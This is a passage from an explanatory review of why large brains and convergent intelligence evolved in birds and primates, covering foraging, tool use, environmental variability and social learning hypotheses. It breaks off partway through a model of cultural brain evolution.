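A better way to separate the demands of finding food from the energy it provides is to test the specific ability that finding it requires. Rich food might support any kind of brain growth, but only the need to find scattered food predicts better spatial memory. *Understanding the human brain* (DeCasien, Barton and Higham) reviews evidence that, among the lemurs tested, the species that depends most on fruit remembers places better than the one that depends most on leaves. Chimpanzees also have more accurate spatial memory than bonobos, which rely less on patchy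 food.

Brain anatomy fits the foraging explanation less well. Across primates, species with richer diets tend to have a relatively smaller hippocampus, a region important for spatial memory. The review suggests that insect-eaters may explain this pattern, because they catch prey where they happen to meet it. It also suggests that fruit could have enlarged the brain through vision instead, because fruit-eaters have to pick out ripe fruit and handle it precisely. The relative sizes of two visual structures explain roughly 35 to 45% of the variation in relative brain size across primates. If vision explains the link between fruit and large brains, the link is weak evidence about reasoning or planning.

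### Genes and the direction of cause

Genes offer another way to study the order of events. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (Leadbeater and Thornton, 2025) summarises a study in which Teja and colleagues looked for genes linked to both brain size and diet in 50 primates. Many of the genes they found help build the nervous system or control metabolism. Teja and colleagues concluded that changes in diet quality had strengthened selection on genes that affect relative brain size.

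They reached this conclusion with phylogenetic path analysis, which works roughly as follows:

1. The researchers draw several diagrams of possible causes, such as diet → selection on genes → brain size.
2. Each diagram implies that some variables should be unrelated once others are held constant. In this example, diet should tell us nothing more about brain size once selection on the genes is known.
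3. Phylogenetic regressions test these predictions.
4. The researchers prefer the diagrams whose predictions fail least, with a penalty for complexity.

Researchers can use the method to rule out a diagram, but not always to determine which way the arrows point. For example, brain size → selection on genes → diet implies the same independence as the original chain. To choose between them, researchers need another variable or some knowledge of biology or timing. In the dispute over group size, Powell and colleagues similarly object that path analysis arranges regression results according to a causal story but cannot identify the causes by itself.

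Teja and colleagues favour a feedback loop in which cleverer animals find better food, the extra energy supports more brain growth, and larger brains help the animals find even better food. The genetic evidence fits this idea but does not show how much of the effect came from the energy and how much from the difficulty of finding the food.

### Chickadees and the memory for hidden food

Research on chickadees, small North American songbirds, avoids much of this difficulty because it compares individuals and populations within a species. Chickadees hide thousands of seeds and other food and recover them in winter. Vladimir Pravosudov and colleagues have studied them for almost 30 years, and Leadbeater and Thornton call the work the textbook example of harsh environments selecting for spatial learning.

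Much of this research concerns mountain chickadees in the Sierra Nevada of California. Winters are longer and snowier at higher elevations, so birds there depend more on stored food. The researchers fit wild birds with electronic leg tags and hang up groups of eight feeders that read the tags. Only one feeder in the group opens for each bird. They count how many wrong feeders a bird visits before it reaches the right one. A bird with good spatial memory soon makes few errors.

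Birds from high elevations generally did better than birds from lower elevations, and they had a larger hippocampus with more neurons. At high elevation, young birds that made fewer errors were more likely to survive their first winter. Performance was also associated with genetic differences, so selection had heritable variation to act on. This kind of evidence was missing for the Australian magpies.

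The survival result is still a correlation, since good health might help a bird both learn quickly and survive the winter. But an advantage from memory would also explain why the birds that rely most on stored food remember best and have a larger hippocampus. Energy supply is a poor explanation, since the birds with better memories live where winter food is harder to get. This is the clearest evidence in the ecological literature that the need to find food can itself select for a mental ability.

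Few other studies have found anything comparable. Leadbeater and Thornton report a review of studies that tried to link individual animals' test scores to survival, breeding or foraging success in the wild, 70% of which found no effect. Hunger on the day of a test can distort a score, many samples are small, and being cleverer may put an animal at a disadvantage in some other way. The chickadee result may be clear partly because the test measures a skill the birds need to survive.

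### Specialised memory or general intelligence

In 2002 Pravosudov and Nicola Clayton compared black-capped chickadees from Alaska and Colorado. The Alaskan birds stored more food and were better at remembering locations, but no better at remembering colours. This looks like selection for a specialised memory. A later experiment by Timothy Roth, Lara LaDage and Pravosudov suggests a broader difference. They raised chickadees from Alaska and Kansas in the same conditions from about ten days old, and the Alaskan birds were better at solving an unfamiliar problem. But the Alaskan birds were also less wary of new things, so boldness may explain part of the difference.

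*Heliconius* butterflies provide a clearer case of specialisation. They feed on pollen and remember routes between scattered plants, and the brain regions that store such memories have expanded greatly. They have better long-term visual memory than related butterflies, but Leadbeater and Thornton report that *Heliconius* are no better at learning smells. Different cells in those brain regions handle sight and smell, so selection could improve one without the other.

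A varied diet may favour general flexibility more than a scattered one does, because the animal has to work out how to obtain many kinds of food. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* describes a comparison of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse, in 567 animals from 36 species. Species with more varied diets did better, particularly among primates, and group size did not explain the result. Inhibitory control is useful well beyond feeding, so this is some evidence for a general benefit. Among common pheasants, however, individuals that did poorly on such tests ate a wider range of foods.

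Even the favourable result links a varied diet only to self-control, and we would need further evidence to connect it with causal reasoning, imagination or planning. The chickadees show that selection for finding food can improve the memory that the task requires. The ecological hypothesis can explain the convergent cognitive profile only if foraging also poses problems that reward those other abilities, such as getting food that an animal can reach only with a tool.

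## Tool use and the handling of objects in crows, parrots and primates

The technical intelligence hypothesis holds that handling objects, extracting hidden food and using tools selected for intelligence. Sue Parker and Kathleen Gibson proposed an influential version in 1977, about primates that eat many kinds of food and have to dig up, peel or crack open some of it. Biologists call getting food this way extractive foraging. Such food tends to be nutritious, and only animals that can extract it compete for it.

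Richard Byrne, who had also worked on Machiavellian intelligence, was more interested in the techniques animals use to handle food. Seed and colleagues describe how gorillas prepare nettles and other well-defended plants in several organised steps, using each hand for a different job. Byrne's team recorded 72 ways of handling food in mountain gorillas. Preparing food may be harder for gorillas than finding it, which Humphrey had thought took little intelligence.

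Food that has to be extracted, such as grubs and nuts, could reward intelligence in several ways. The steps work only in the right order, so an animal that keeps track of its progress wastes less effort. It also has to aim carefully, because a bad blow can send a nut flying. When it uses a tool, it has to follow effects beyond its own body, such as what a stick does to a grub or a stone does to a nut. This pressure is more directly connected to causal reasoning than living in groups or finding scattered fruit, because the task is to make one object affect another.

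### Hooks, tool sets and hammers

New Caledonian crows use tools to get beetle larvae out of wood. To make a hook, a crow snaps off a forked twig, strips away the leaves and bark, and shapes the stub at the fork with its bill. In some regions, crows also cut barbed tools from pandanus leaves. They cut the leaf in one to four steps, so the tool has a thick end to hold and a thin end to probe with.

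The crows seem to inherit part of this skill. In *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, Colbourne and Auersperg (2025) report that crows raised without a tool-using adult still develop basic stick use. Stepped tools probably require more learning. Captive adults that were already good with sticks did not make stepped tools when given pandanus leaves, and young wild crows take a year or more to make them as well as adults do.

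Betty, the crow that bent a wire into a hook, may also have relied on an inherited behavior, since researchers later found that some wild crows bend the handles of their stick tools. But Betty bent a new material for a new purpose, as the wild crows bend the handle and not the hook.

Captive crows can also build tools out of parts. In 2018 Auguste von Bayern and colleagues gave eight crows short pieces that fitted together, none of them long enough to reach the food. Four crows joined pieces into a working tool without training, and one of them made tools from three and four pieces.

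The Goffin's cockatoo, a parrot from the Tanimbar islands of Indonesia, does not seem to have an inherited specialisation for tools. Its beak suits husking seeds, and individuals hold sticks in different ways, some with a foot. Only some wild birds use tools, but the tools they use include complex sets for a single job. In 2023 Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and colleagues gave ten captive cockatoos a box with a cashew behind a paper membrane. A bird had to punch through the membrane with a short pointed stick, then fish out the nut with a longer piece of drinking straw. Most of the birds learned to do it. When they had to carry the tools to the box, some slotted the stick into the straw and took both in one trip. Most of the birds that carried tools tended to bring both only when the box had a membrane, which suggests they knew in advance when they would need two tools.

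Chimpanzees and some capuchins crack nuts by setting them on a hard surface and hitting them with a stone. If a nut rolls away, the animal puts it back in position. Bearded capuchins that opened palm nuts with tools gained 46% more calories. Even so, some populations never crack nuts. Some chimpanzees west of the Sassandra river in Ivory Coast do, but those to the east do not, although they have plenty of nuts and stones. Chimpanzees rarely invent the technique alone and depend heavily on learning it from others.

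Nut-cracking does not guarantee more flexible tool use. In tests reviewed by Seed and colleagues, most of the gorillas and orang-utans used a short stick to get a longer one the first time they needed to. Most New Caledonian crows also tried to get the longer tool. Capuchins, which can crack nuts, did poorly on tests of this kind and often kept trying to reach the food with the tool they had.

### Brain size, innovation and dexterity

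Dunbar found no relationship in primates between extractive foraging and neocortex ratio. This is weaker evidence against Parker and Gibson than it appears, because they proposed that extractive foraging mattered in combination with a varied diet. Chimpanzees, orang-utans and capuchins forage extractively, eat a varied diet and have large brains for their size.

In *The coevolution of innovation and technical intelligence in primates*, Navarrete, Reader and colleagues (2016) used 584 published reports of primates doing something new, and classed the 45% that involved tools as technical innovations. They tested whether species with more innovations had larger brains, allowing for shared ancestry and for how much researchers had studied each species. The table gives the P-values. A value below 0.05 means that a link at least this strong would appear less than 5% of the time if there were no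 real link.

| | Absolute brain size | Relative brain size |
|---|---|---|
| Technical innovation, all 167 species | 0.005 | 0.12 |
| Other innovation, all 167 species | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Technical innovation, 48 species with any innovation | 0.001 | 0.027 |
| Other innovation, 48 species with any innovation | 0.012 | 0.26 |

Navarrete and colleagues found that technical innovation had the stronger link with brain size throughout. In the 71 species with enough data, the link was still barely significant (P = 0.043) after they allowed for body size, group size, diet breadth, life history and learning from others. When they added new ways of extracting food to the technical category, the direct link disappeared. In primates, then, the evidence for a link with brain size is stronger for tool use than for extracting food in general. They did not try to determine whether innovation or the larger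 brain came first, because they expected each to affect the other.

Birds show a similar pattern. In an earlier study, Overington and colleagues found that new foraging techniques, which they defined to include extraction, were more closely associated with brain size than new foods were. Audet, Couture and colleagues (2024), in *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild*, gave captive songbirds and their relatives problems to solve. Species with more technical innovations in the wild did better, as did species with larger brains, but eating new foods in the wild did not predict performance. These results connect the field reports with a direct test of ability. Lefebvre (2013), in *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission in birds, non-human primates*, links innovation and tool use to the size of the cortex in primates and of two regions with similar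 functions in birds, and attributes the resemblance to convergence.

Dexterity gives another way to test the hypothesis. For *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality* (2016), Heldstab, Kosonen and colleagues watched 36 primate species handling food in zoos and sorted 962 bouts into eight types of hand use. The types fell into a rough order of difficulty, because species that managed a harder one could usually manage the easier ones too. Moving the fingers separately ranked above moving them together, and handling two objects at once ranked above using both hands on one.

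Tool-using species scored on average 0.92 of a step higher than the others. Extractive foragers scored about half a step higher, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.056). Species with larger brains for their size also scored higher, even after the researchers allowed for the size of foraging groups. Species that spend more time on the ground, where they need their hands less for climbing, scored higher too. Tool use alone explained only about an eighth of the variation in dexterity.

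### Animals that could use tools but rarely do

Rooks are hard for the hypothesis to explain. Nobody has recorded them using tools in the wild, but captive rooks have used and made tools in several tasks, and some bent wire into hooks as Betty did. One group of captive blue jays tore up paper and used the pieces to rake in food pellets. Wild bonobos hardly ever use tools to feed, but in zoos and sanctuaries their tool use is about as varied as chimpanzees'. In a survey of a dozen zoos, nearly all the gorillas used tools.

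If tool use selected for the intelligence it requires, bonobos, gorillas and rooks may have that intelligence because their ancestors used tools and later gave them up. This is plausible for bonobos and gorillas, since all the great apes can use tools. It is less plausible for rooks, because only two corvids, the New Caledonian crow and the Hawaiian crow, seem to normally develop tool use, and both evolved on islands with little competition for hidden prey.

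A better reply is that rooks get over half their food by digging for grain, worms and insects, which could have selected for some of the same skills. This broader version of the hypothesis might explain rooks, which the version limited to tool use cannot. In primates, however, the statistical evidence is weaker for extracting food than for using tools. The evidence from birds is more favourable, but it does not separate the two behaviours.

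Seed and colleagues suggest that tool use may express an intelligence that already existed. Most corvids can dig and hammer with their beaks, and gorillas can usually tear food open, so they would gain little from tools. The usefulness of tools can also vary within a species. Woodpecker finches in the dry zone of one Galápagos island catch half their prey with tools during dry periods, while those in the wet forest, where prey is easier to reach, seldom use them.

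Tool use is probably more often a result of intelligence than its original cause.

Once tool use becomes routine, it can select for further changes. New Caledonian crows have straighter bills than most corvids and more overlap between the fields of view of their two eyes, which helps them aim a tool. These anatomical changes do not show whether tool use also selected for better reasoning.

Colbourne and Auersperg think many capable species don't use tools because they lack the motivation. In their view, animals discover tools because they enjoy combining objects, even without a reward. Auersperg and colleagues gave parrots and corvids blocks, balls, rings and sticks, along with boards that had holes, tubes and poles, but no food reward. Only Goffin's cockatoos and young New Caledonian crows combined three loose objects. The crows mostly pushed things into holes, while the cockatoos also stacked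 rings on poles, which fits their more varied use of tools. The cockatoos combined objects before any of their group had begun to use tools, though the habit could still have evolved because it helped their ancestors find hidden food.

### What the body makes possible

An animal's body also limits what it can do with objects. Osvath, Kabadayi and Jacobs (2014), in *Independent Evolution of Similar Complex Cognitive Skills*, argue that these limits may matter as much as selection pressures. An animal that can grasp, turn, pull and press things gets more varied feedback from its actions, so it has more to learn from as it grows up. It also has more ways to respond when a new pressure arises. Similar intelligence could evolve repeatedly because several lineages started with bodies and brains that allowed it.

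Osvath and colleagues distinguish convergent evolution from parallel evolution, in which lineages build similar traits from the same inherited parts. The wings of birds and insects are convergent because they evolved from different structures, while those of birds and bats are parallel because both are modified forelimbs inherited from a common ancestor. If intelligence in crows and apes evolved from shared brain components, its repeated evolution may depend partly on rare events in their common past. Osvath and colleagues suggest comparing how cognitive skills develop in young animals, since similar developmental sequences would point to parallel evolution.

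Carnivores fit this proposal fairly well. An earlier study found no link between their brain size and forelimb dexterity, and Heldstab and colleagues suggest that paws may have limited what selection could achieve. Parrots fit it less well. A kea cannot hold a stick straight in its curved beak, but some kea have learned to use stick tools. Dolphins have no grasping limbs, though some carry sponges while foraging. A versatile body may help intelligence evolve without being necessary for it. The proposal is hard to test until someone can measure how many ways of acting a body allows.

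### Whether chained associations are enough

Nut-cracking looks like the work of an animal that has the whole sequence in mind. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, question whether animals need to remember sequences in order to learn them. Leadbeater and Thornton explain their alternative, associative chaining, in which a stimulus that leads to a reward becomes rewarding in itself. For a chimpanzee, it might work like this:

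1. A young chimpanzee eats from nuts that others have opened, and the sight of an open nut becomes rewarding.
2. The chimpanzee happens to hit a nut hard enough to open it. The sight of the open nut rewards the blow.
3. A nut lying on a hard surface, with a stone nearby, now becomes rewarding too, because it leads to an open nut.
4. This in turn rewards putting a nut on a hard surface, and so on back to picking one up.

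Chaining lets an animal learn a sequence of actions one step at a time, starting with the last. If an animal chooses at random among ten actions at each step of a three-step task, it will complete the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts. But if it often encounters the task partly finished, and one success is enough to learn a step, it can learn the last step in about ten attempts and each earlier step in about ten more, for a total of about 30. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (2016) adds that chaining works best for short sequences, or when the animal already has some useful tendency. The crows' inherited habit of poking sticks into holes would be one such tendency.

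*Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence hypothesis* (Lind, Wartel and colleagues, 2025) defends the idea that an improved ability to represent the order of stimuli set humans apart. Even if this is right, an animal could understand how a tool works without remembering long sequences.

Transfer tests address that possibility by changing a problem so that a learned cue no longer gives the answer. Seed and colleagues gave eight rooks a horizontal tube with food between two traps. One trap had a black disc at the bottom and caught the food. The other was harmless, either because a disc at the top let the food slide across or because it had no disc and the food fell through to the bird. Seven of the rooks learned to avoid the working trap in 30 to 140 trials.

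The researchers then gave these seven birds two new problems, both containing only the harmless traps. In one, they blocked the ends of the tube, so the bird had to pull the food away from the disc and let it fall through the open trap. In the other, they lowered the tube onto a shelf so that nothing could fall out, and the bird had to pull the food across the disc. A rule of always approaching or always avoiding the disc could therefore not solve both problems. Six rooks performed at chance, and one solved both. In a similar test that let chimpanzees use their fingers instead of a tool, all eight learned the original problem and one also solved both new ones.

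Chimpanzees with experience of the trap problem quickly solved a version that differed in size, shape, colour and material, while inexperienced ones failed to solve it in 150 trials. New Caledonian crows also transferred what they had learned to a different-looking version. Seed and colleagues conclude that the successful animals had learned something about how objects behave, such as that food cannot pass through a solid barrier. This is good evidence against the simplest associative rule, but only two of the fifteen animals passed the strictest test, and the rest may have relied on how the trap looked.

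The structure of natural tool use also challenges chaining as an explanation. *Measuring hierarchical structure across hominid percussive tool-use sequences* (2026) reports that Markov models cannot capture the structure of chimpanzees' action sequences. In the simplest Markov model, the next action depends only on the current one. But a chimpanzee that learned to crack nuts by chaining would also respond to the state of the nut, which depends on everything the animal has done to it so far. Its actions could therefore form complex patterns without the animal representing the whole sequence.

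## Large brains as protection against a changing environment

Like the woodpecker finches that turn to tools in dry periods, a bird that can change its way of feeding may survive a bad year that kills others. The cognitive buffer hypothesis applies this idea to the evolution of large brains in general. It combines four claims, which researchers can test separately:

1. Changes in climate, food or habitat threaten animals' survival.
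2. Animals with larger brains are more likely to respond with new behaviour, such as switching to another food.
3. The new behaviour lowers their mortality.
4. Their longer lives repay the time and energy it takes to grow a large brain.

The hypothesis needs the fourth claim because an animal that spends years developing a large brain and then dies young gets little in return.

Environmental change could also favour smaller brains if it causes regular food shortages. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* points out that a starving animal cannot cut its brain's energy use. A larger brain might therefore be a disadvantage unless it helps the animal find enough extra food to support it.

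### When learning beats a fixed response

Suppose an animal has to choose between two feeding places on *T* occasions during its life. An innate preference for one of them is right with probability *q*, so it leads to *qT* correct choices on average. An animal that learns guesses on the first *k* occasions and is right half the time. After that it is right with probability *r*. Learning also has a cost *c*, counted in correct choices, for the larger brain and slower growth. Learning wins when

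0.5k + r(T − k) − c > qT

Let *k* be 10, *r* be 0.95 and *c* be 5. Over 100 occasions the learner scores 5 + 85.5 − 5 = 85.5, so learning wins if *q* is below 0.855. Over 20 occasions it scores 5 + 9.5 − 5 = 9.5, which is less than an animal would score by guessing every time, so learning wins only if *q* is below 0.475.

The same inequality can take this form:

q < r − [(r − 0.5)k + c]/T

The part in square brackets is the total loss from learning, here equal to 9.5 correct choices. A long life spreads that loss over more occasions, so the hypothesis predicts that large brains and long lives go together. The two could also reinforce each other, because if learning keeps an animal alive for longer, *T* rises and learning becomes even more beneficial. The inequality leaves out the risk of a fatal mistake, such as eating a poisonous berry, which would favour an innate response.

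The effect of environmental change depends on its timing. If the same feeding place is better for thousands of generations, selection can produce an innate preference that is nearly always right. If the better place changes unpredictably between generations, *q* falls towards 0.5 and a long-lived learner does much better than an animal with an innate preference. But if the better place switches during an animal's life, the learner has to start again each time. With a switch every 20 occasions, the learner in the example scores 67.5 out of 100. With a switch every 10, it is still guessing when the next switch comes and scores 45, which is worse than an innate preference that is right half the time.

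David Stephens made the general argument in 1991. Learning pays best when conditions are predictable within a lifetime but unpredictable between generations, so it is too simple to say that change favours learning. (Timing may matter in a similar way for artificial networks trained on varied tasks.)

Aimee Dunlap and Stephens later tested how predictability affects the evolution of learning in fruit flies. *Origins of Knowledge* reports that they paired an unpleasant taste with a colour or a smell for dozens of generations, and that the reliability of these associations shaped what the flies evolved to learn. This is direct evidence that the pattern of events in an environment can select for learning, though it does not show that it selects for larger brains. Comparisons between living species are harder to interpret. *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*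 (Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo, 2019) points out that they depend on assumptions about the evolutionary past that researchers often cannot check.

### New places and long lives

People have introduced many bird species to new regions, and many of these introductions failed. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues analysed more than 600 of them. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves. These species also tended to show new feeding behaviours more often in the wild, which suggests that flexibility helped them settle.

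These introductions are useful evidence because people chose where the birds went, whereas in most cases large-brained animals might have moved into difficult places by themselves. But a new environment does not necessarily change much, and a bird that survives the first few years may then face similar conditions every year.

Insects provide similar evidence. *Brain size predicts bees' tolerance to urban environments* compares 89 bee species and reports that those living in cities tend to have larger brains for their body size than those in forests or on farmland. Cities are probably too recent to have caused such differences between species. More likely, species with larger brains were better at moving in.

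Sol's group also tested whether large brains go with lower mortality, in *Big-brained birds survive better in nature* (Sol, Székely and colleagues, 2007). They collected adult death rates for 303 wild populations of 224 bird species. Species with larger brains for their body size had lower mortality, in an analysis that accounted for relatedness and regional differences. Harvard Gazette's *big brains better for birds* (2007) illustrates the comparison with cockatoos and two kinds of grouse, the willow ptarmigan and the spruce grouse, which weigh about as much as the cockatoos but have brains three to four times smaller.

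This result has two other possible explanations. A large-brained bird might live longer because it is better at avoiding hawks, which has little to do with environmental change. And birds that grow slowly and lay few eggs tend to live long anyway, so their way of life might explain both their large brains and their low mortality.

Smeele, Conde and colleagues (2022), in *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots*, addressed the second problem with zoo records of 133,818 parrots. They estimated life expectancy for 217 species, from less than 2 years in one small fig parrot to more than 35 in the scarlet macaw. Species with larger brains for their size tended to live longer. The coefficient for relative brain size fell only from 0.22 to 0.18 when the analysis included developmental time and the number of eggs. The link should have disappeared if it existed only because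 large brains take longer to grow.

These parrots probably lived longer because they evolved to age more slowly, not because they were better at solving problems in the wild, since zoos protect them from predators and hunger. A heritable variant that slows ageing does little good when most members of a species die early, but it becomes more useful if flexible behaviour keeps more of them alive long enough to benefit. Alternatively, long lives may have come first and made learning more worthwhile. Smeele and colleagues did not fully test this alternative, though they would have expected it to produce a strong effect of diet, which they did not find.

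### Brain size in variable habitats

If change selects for large brains, birds in changeable places should tend to have them. Sayol, Maspons and colleagues (2016), in *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds*, measured the skulls of 1,217 species and used 15 years of satellite images to estimate how much plant growth varied where each species lived. Among birds that stay in one region all year, brains were larger relative to body size where plant growth varied more between seasons and between years, and where snow lay for longer.

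The variation between years fits Stephens's argument better than the variation between seasons. Winter comes every year, so selection could produce an innate response to it, such as growing thicker feathers in autumn. A food shortage that comes only in some years is harder to prepare for in this way.

Overall, environmental variation accounted for only 4% of the variation in brain size, but for 19% among woodpeckers and their relatives and 44% among owls. The link remained after Sayol and colleagues allowed for diet, developmental time and three measures of social life. None of the social measures was associated with relative brain size.

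Migratory birds avoid the worst season by leaving, and their brain size was unrelated to variation in plant growth, which fits the hypothesis. But migrants that travelled further also had smaller brains, possibly because long flights leave less energy for the brain.

Tests of the hypothesis in primates have generally been inconclusive. Sayol and colleagues suggest that this may be because most primates live in fairly mild tropical places. Whatever the reason, these results limit how much the hypothesis can explain, because a pressure can account for the resemblance between crows and apes only if it acted on both.

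### Whether large brains came before the move

Sayol and colleagues' reconstructions suggest that birds evolved larger brains after moving from the tropics to more seasonal regions, but the researchers could not rule out that the birds' brains were already large when they arrived. In *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds* (2017), Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero tested whether large brains help birds in variable habitats, and whether the large brains or the move to those habitats came first.

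To test the benefit, they used the North American Breeding Bird Survey, in which volunteers count birds along the same roads every year. For each of 126 species, they separated the long-term trend from the yearly ups and downs. Leaving out the corrections for differences between routes and observers, the model is:

log(abundance in year t) = average + trend × t + γₜ

Here γₜ is how far the population was above or below its trend in year *t*. The more γ varies, the less stable the population. If the standard deviation of γ is 0.1, a typical good or bad year is about 10% above or below the trend. If it is 0.4, a typical good year is about 50% above and a typical bad year about a third below.

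Small-brained species had less stable populations where temperature or rainfall was variable and unpredictable, while large-brained species had fairly stable populations everywhere. In the mildest conditions, brain size made almost no difference. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, which is harder to explain by large-brained birds being better at avoiding hawks, since a general ability to avoid predators should be useful in mild places too. A stable population does not prove that fewer birds died, because a species can also replace its losses quickly. But differences in breeding rate did not account for the effect of brain size.

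Fristoe and colleagues then examined whether large brains evolved before or after lineages moved into variable habitats, using 1,288 non-migratory species. They classed each species' brain as moderate or large for its body, and its habitat as stable or variable. From the evolutionary tree, they estimated how often lineages changed from one class to another. They repeated this with several cut-offs between the classes, because brain size and climate have no natural dividing lines.

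| Possible explanation | What it predicts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Variable habitats selected for large brains | Large brains evolve more often in variable habitats than in stable ones | No support with any cut-off, and some evidence of the opposite with one |
| Large brains helped birds move into variable habitats | Large-brained lineages move into variable habitats more often than others | Strong support with most cut-offs |

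With brain size and habitat variability each split at the median, large-brained lineages moved from stable to variable habitats at nearly three times the rate of other lineages. Parrots and hornbills seem to have evolved large brains without living in particularly variable climates. Many corvids live in variable climates today, but it is unclear whether their ancestors did before evolving large brains.

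This is a serious problem for the hypothesis, because parrots and corvids are the birds whose intelligence most needs explaining. Large brains do seem to protect birds from change, but they may have evolved for another reason and only later provided that protection. The same doubt about the order of events applies to the other proposed pressures.

One could reply that the researchers measured the wrong kind of change. Parrots and hornbills live in stable climates, but the fruit they eat ripens at different times and in different places. Fristoe and colleagues accept this but warn against defining "variability" too broadly. Remembering where fruit ripens and coping with an unexpected drought may require quite different abilities. If both count as responses to change, the cognitive buffer hypothesis begins to include the ecological one and becomes harder to test.

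Another reply is that a large brain uses too much energy to last in a harsh place unless it is useful there. Sayol and colleagues argue that variable habitats could both keep out small-brained species and favour larger brains in the species that survive. This is plausible, but environmental change could explain why ravens have kept their large brains in the far north without explaining how corvids first evolved them.

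Islands provide better evidence that change can lead to larger brains. Birds on a remote island cannot easily leave when food runs short, and plant growth varies more from year to year on islands than on the mainland. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* (Sayol, Downing et al., 2018) compared 110 island species with 1,821 mainland ones. The island birds had larger brains for their body size, even compared with only their closest mainland relatives.

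The larger brains seem to have evolved after the birds reached the islands. The ancestors of island species did not have clearly larger brains than the ancestors of species that stayed on the mainland. The island species had larger brains than their mainland ancestors, but this difference was barely statistically significant.

It is less certain that environmental change was the main cause. In the path analysis that Sayol and colleagues preferred, island life affects brain size by three routes. Multiplying the coefficients along each route gives its contribution:

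| Route from island life to a larger brain | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More variation between years | 0.449 × 0.034 = 0.015 |
| Longer development | 0.322 × 0.155 = 0.050 |
| Direct effect, cause unknown | 0.104 |

By this calculation, variation between years accounts for only about a tenth of the total effect. Crows also fit this explanation poorly. An earlier study of corvids found no link between island life and relative brain size, although the two corvids that normally develop tool use both live on islands.

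### Coping with a small brain

Grouse and their relatives were an exception in the 2016 study, since they do not have larger brains in more variable places. Fristoe and Botero found that this exception is part of a wider pattern. In most of the world, medium-sized brains are the most common among birds that stay all year. In cold regions with unpredictable temperatures, both large and small brains are more common than expected, and medium ones are almost absent. The researchers compared this pattern with 10,000 random samples of species from around the world and concluded that it was very unlikely to be due to chance.

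The large-brained birds in these regions include ravens and Canada jays, according to *Big brains or big guts* from Washington University in St. Louis. Ptarmigan and grouse have small brains and survive the winter on twigs, buds and conifer needles. This food is easy to find even in snow but hard to digest, and the large gut it requires uses energy that could otherwise support a larger brain. The small-brained birds there also tend to raise many young and to have large bodies, which help them withstand cold and hunger. Migratory birds that breed in the same regions do not divide into large-brained and small-brained groups, so the split probably has to do with surviving the winter there.

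The lower mortality that Sol and colleagues found in large-brained birds does not by itself mean that selection favours large brains, because raising many young can make up for dying early. If 90% of the adults in a species survive each year, the population stays level when each adult produces on average 0.1 young a year that survive to adulthood. A species in which only 50% of adults survive can also stay level if each adult produces 0.5.

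How a lineage responds to a changing environment therefore seems to depend on what it already eats and how it breeds. A bird that can digest pine needles has little need to find new foods in winter. If change favours larger brains in some lineages and smaller ones in others, the two effects will partly cancel out in an average across all birds, which may be one reason Sayol and colleagues found such a small effect.

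Even in lineages that respond to a changing environment with larger brains, the change may not favour all four abilities in the convergent cognitive profile. It is most clearly connected with flexibility. Fristoe and Botero note that many large-brained northern birds get through the winter by storing food, foraging in groups or switching between ways of feeding. Storing food need not involve planning, since a bird can inherit the habit without imagining the months ahead, and the ability that harsh winters seem to have improved in chickadees is memory for places.

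## Learning from others as a driver of brain growth

A young orang-utan can learn much of what it needs by watching its mother. Learning from other animals, or social learning, saves time and helps an animal avoid dangerous mistakes. The cultural intelligence hypothesis holds that social learning also makes a large brain worth having, and so selects for one.

Researchers use this name for two different claims. Andrew Whiten, Carel van Schaik and Judith Burkart apply it to many species. They point out that a large brain does little for an animal until the animal has acquired some skills, and that copying is a faster way to acquire them than trial and error. The argument has four steps:

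1. Young animals that grow up near skilled and tolerant companions learn more skills, and harder ones.
2. If these skills help them survive or breed, selection favours the animals that learn best.
3. Learning from others and learning alone share some of the same brain processes, so selection for the first also improves the second.
4. Over many generations, the species becomes better at solving problems even without anyone to copy.

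The third step matters most for convergence. MacLean's lemur study suggested that group life improves only social skills, but this argument explains how living with others could make an animal better at tasks with tubes and tools.

Michael Tomasello and Esther Herrmann think children evolved special skills for absorbing the knowledge of their group, and that other distinctively human abilities develop with the help of these skills. Their claim is only about humans, so it could be true even if social learning had nothing to do with the intelligence of crows or chimpanzees.

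The broader claim also differs from the social brain hypothesis, which holds that a large brain helps an animal deal with the problems its companions pose. The broader claim treats companions as a source of solutions, so an animal may gain more from one tolerant expert than from fifty rivals. This could explain why orang-utans have some of the largest brains among primates even though the adults spend much of their time alone, since the young stay with their mothers for years and can learn from them.

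*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* objects that the drawbacks of group life are too great for animals to accept just to exchange information. But the hypothesis does not have to explain why groups formed, because animals could have come together for safety and then learned from one another. The same paper cites Stuart Altmann's study of baboons, in which females that foraged well as yearlings, around the age of weaning, had greater lifetime reproductive success. It infers that baboons learn to forage too early for culture to matter much. This is not convincing either, because an unweaned baboon can learn from its mother.

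### A model of brains and knowledge

In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) built a simulation on the assumptions that brains use energy and have other drawbacks, that larger brains can hold more useful knowledge, and that this knowledge helps animals survive or have offspring. The knowledge might be about food, predators, tools or rivals, and an animal can learn it alone or from others.

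| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *b* | Brain size, which is inherited |
| *a* | Useful knowledge, which is learned and cannot exceed *b* |
| *s* | Inherited probability of trying to learn from others rather than alone |
| *v* | Inherited tendency to learn from adults other than the parent |
| *l* | Inherited ability to pick out the most knowledgeable adults |
| ζ | Share of its brain that an animal typically fills by learning alone |
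| τ | Share of another animal's knowledge that a learner typically picks up |
| λ | How strongly knowledge reduces the risk of death |
| φ | How strongly knowledge affects an animal's share of births |

The first five can change from animal to animal, while the researchers set the last four for each run. An animal that learns alone acquires on average ζ*b*. One that copies acquires on average τ times what its model knows, where "model" means the animal it copies. Both amounts vary by chance. The animal then dies before breeding with probability

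(b²/10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

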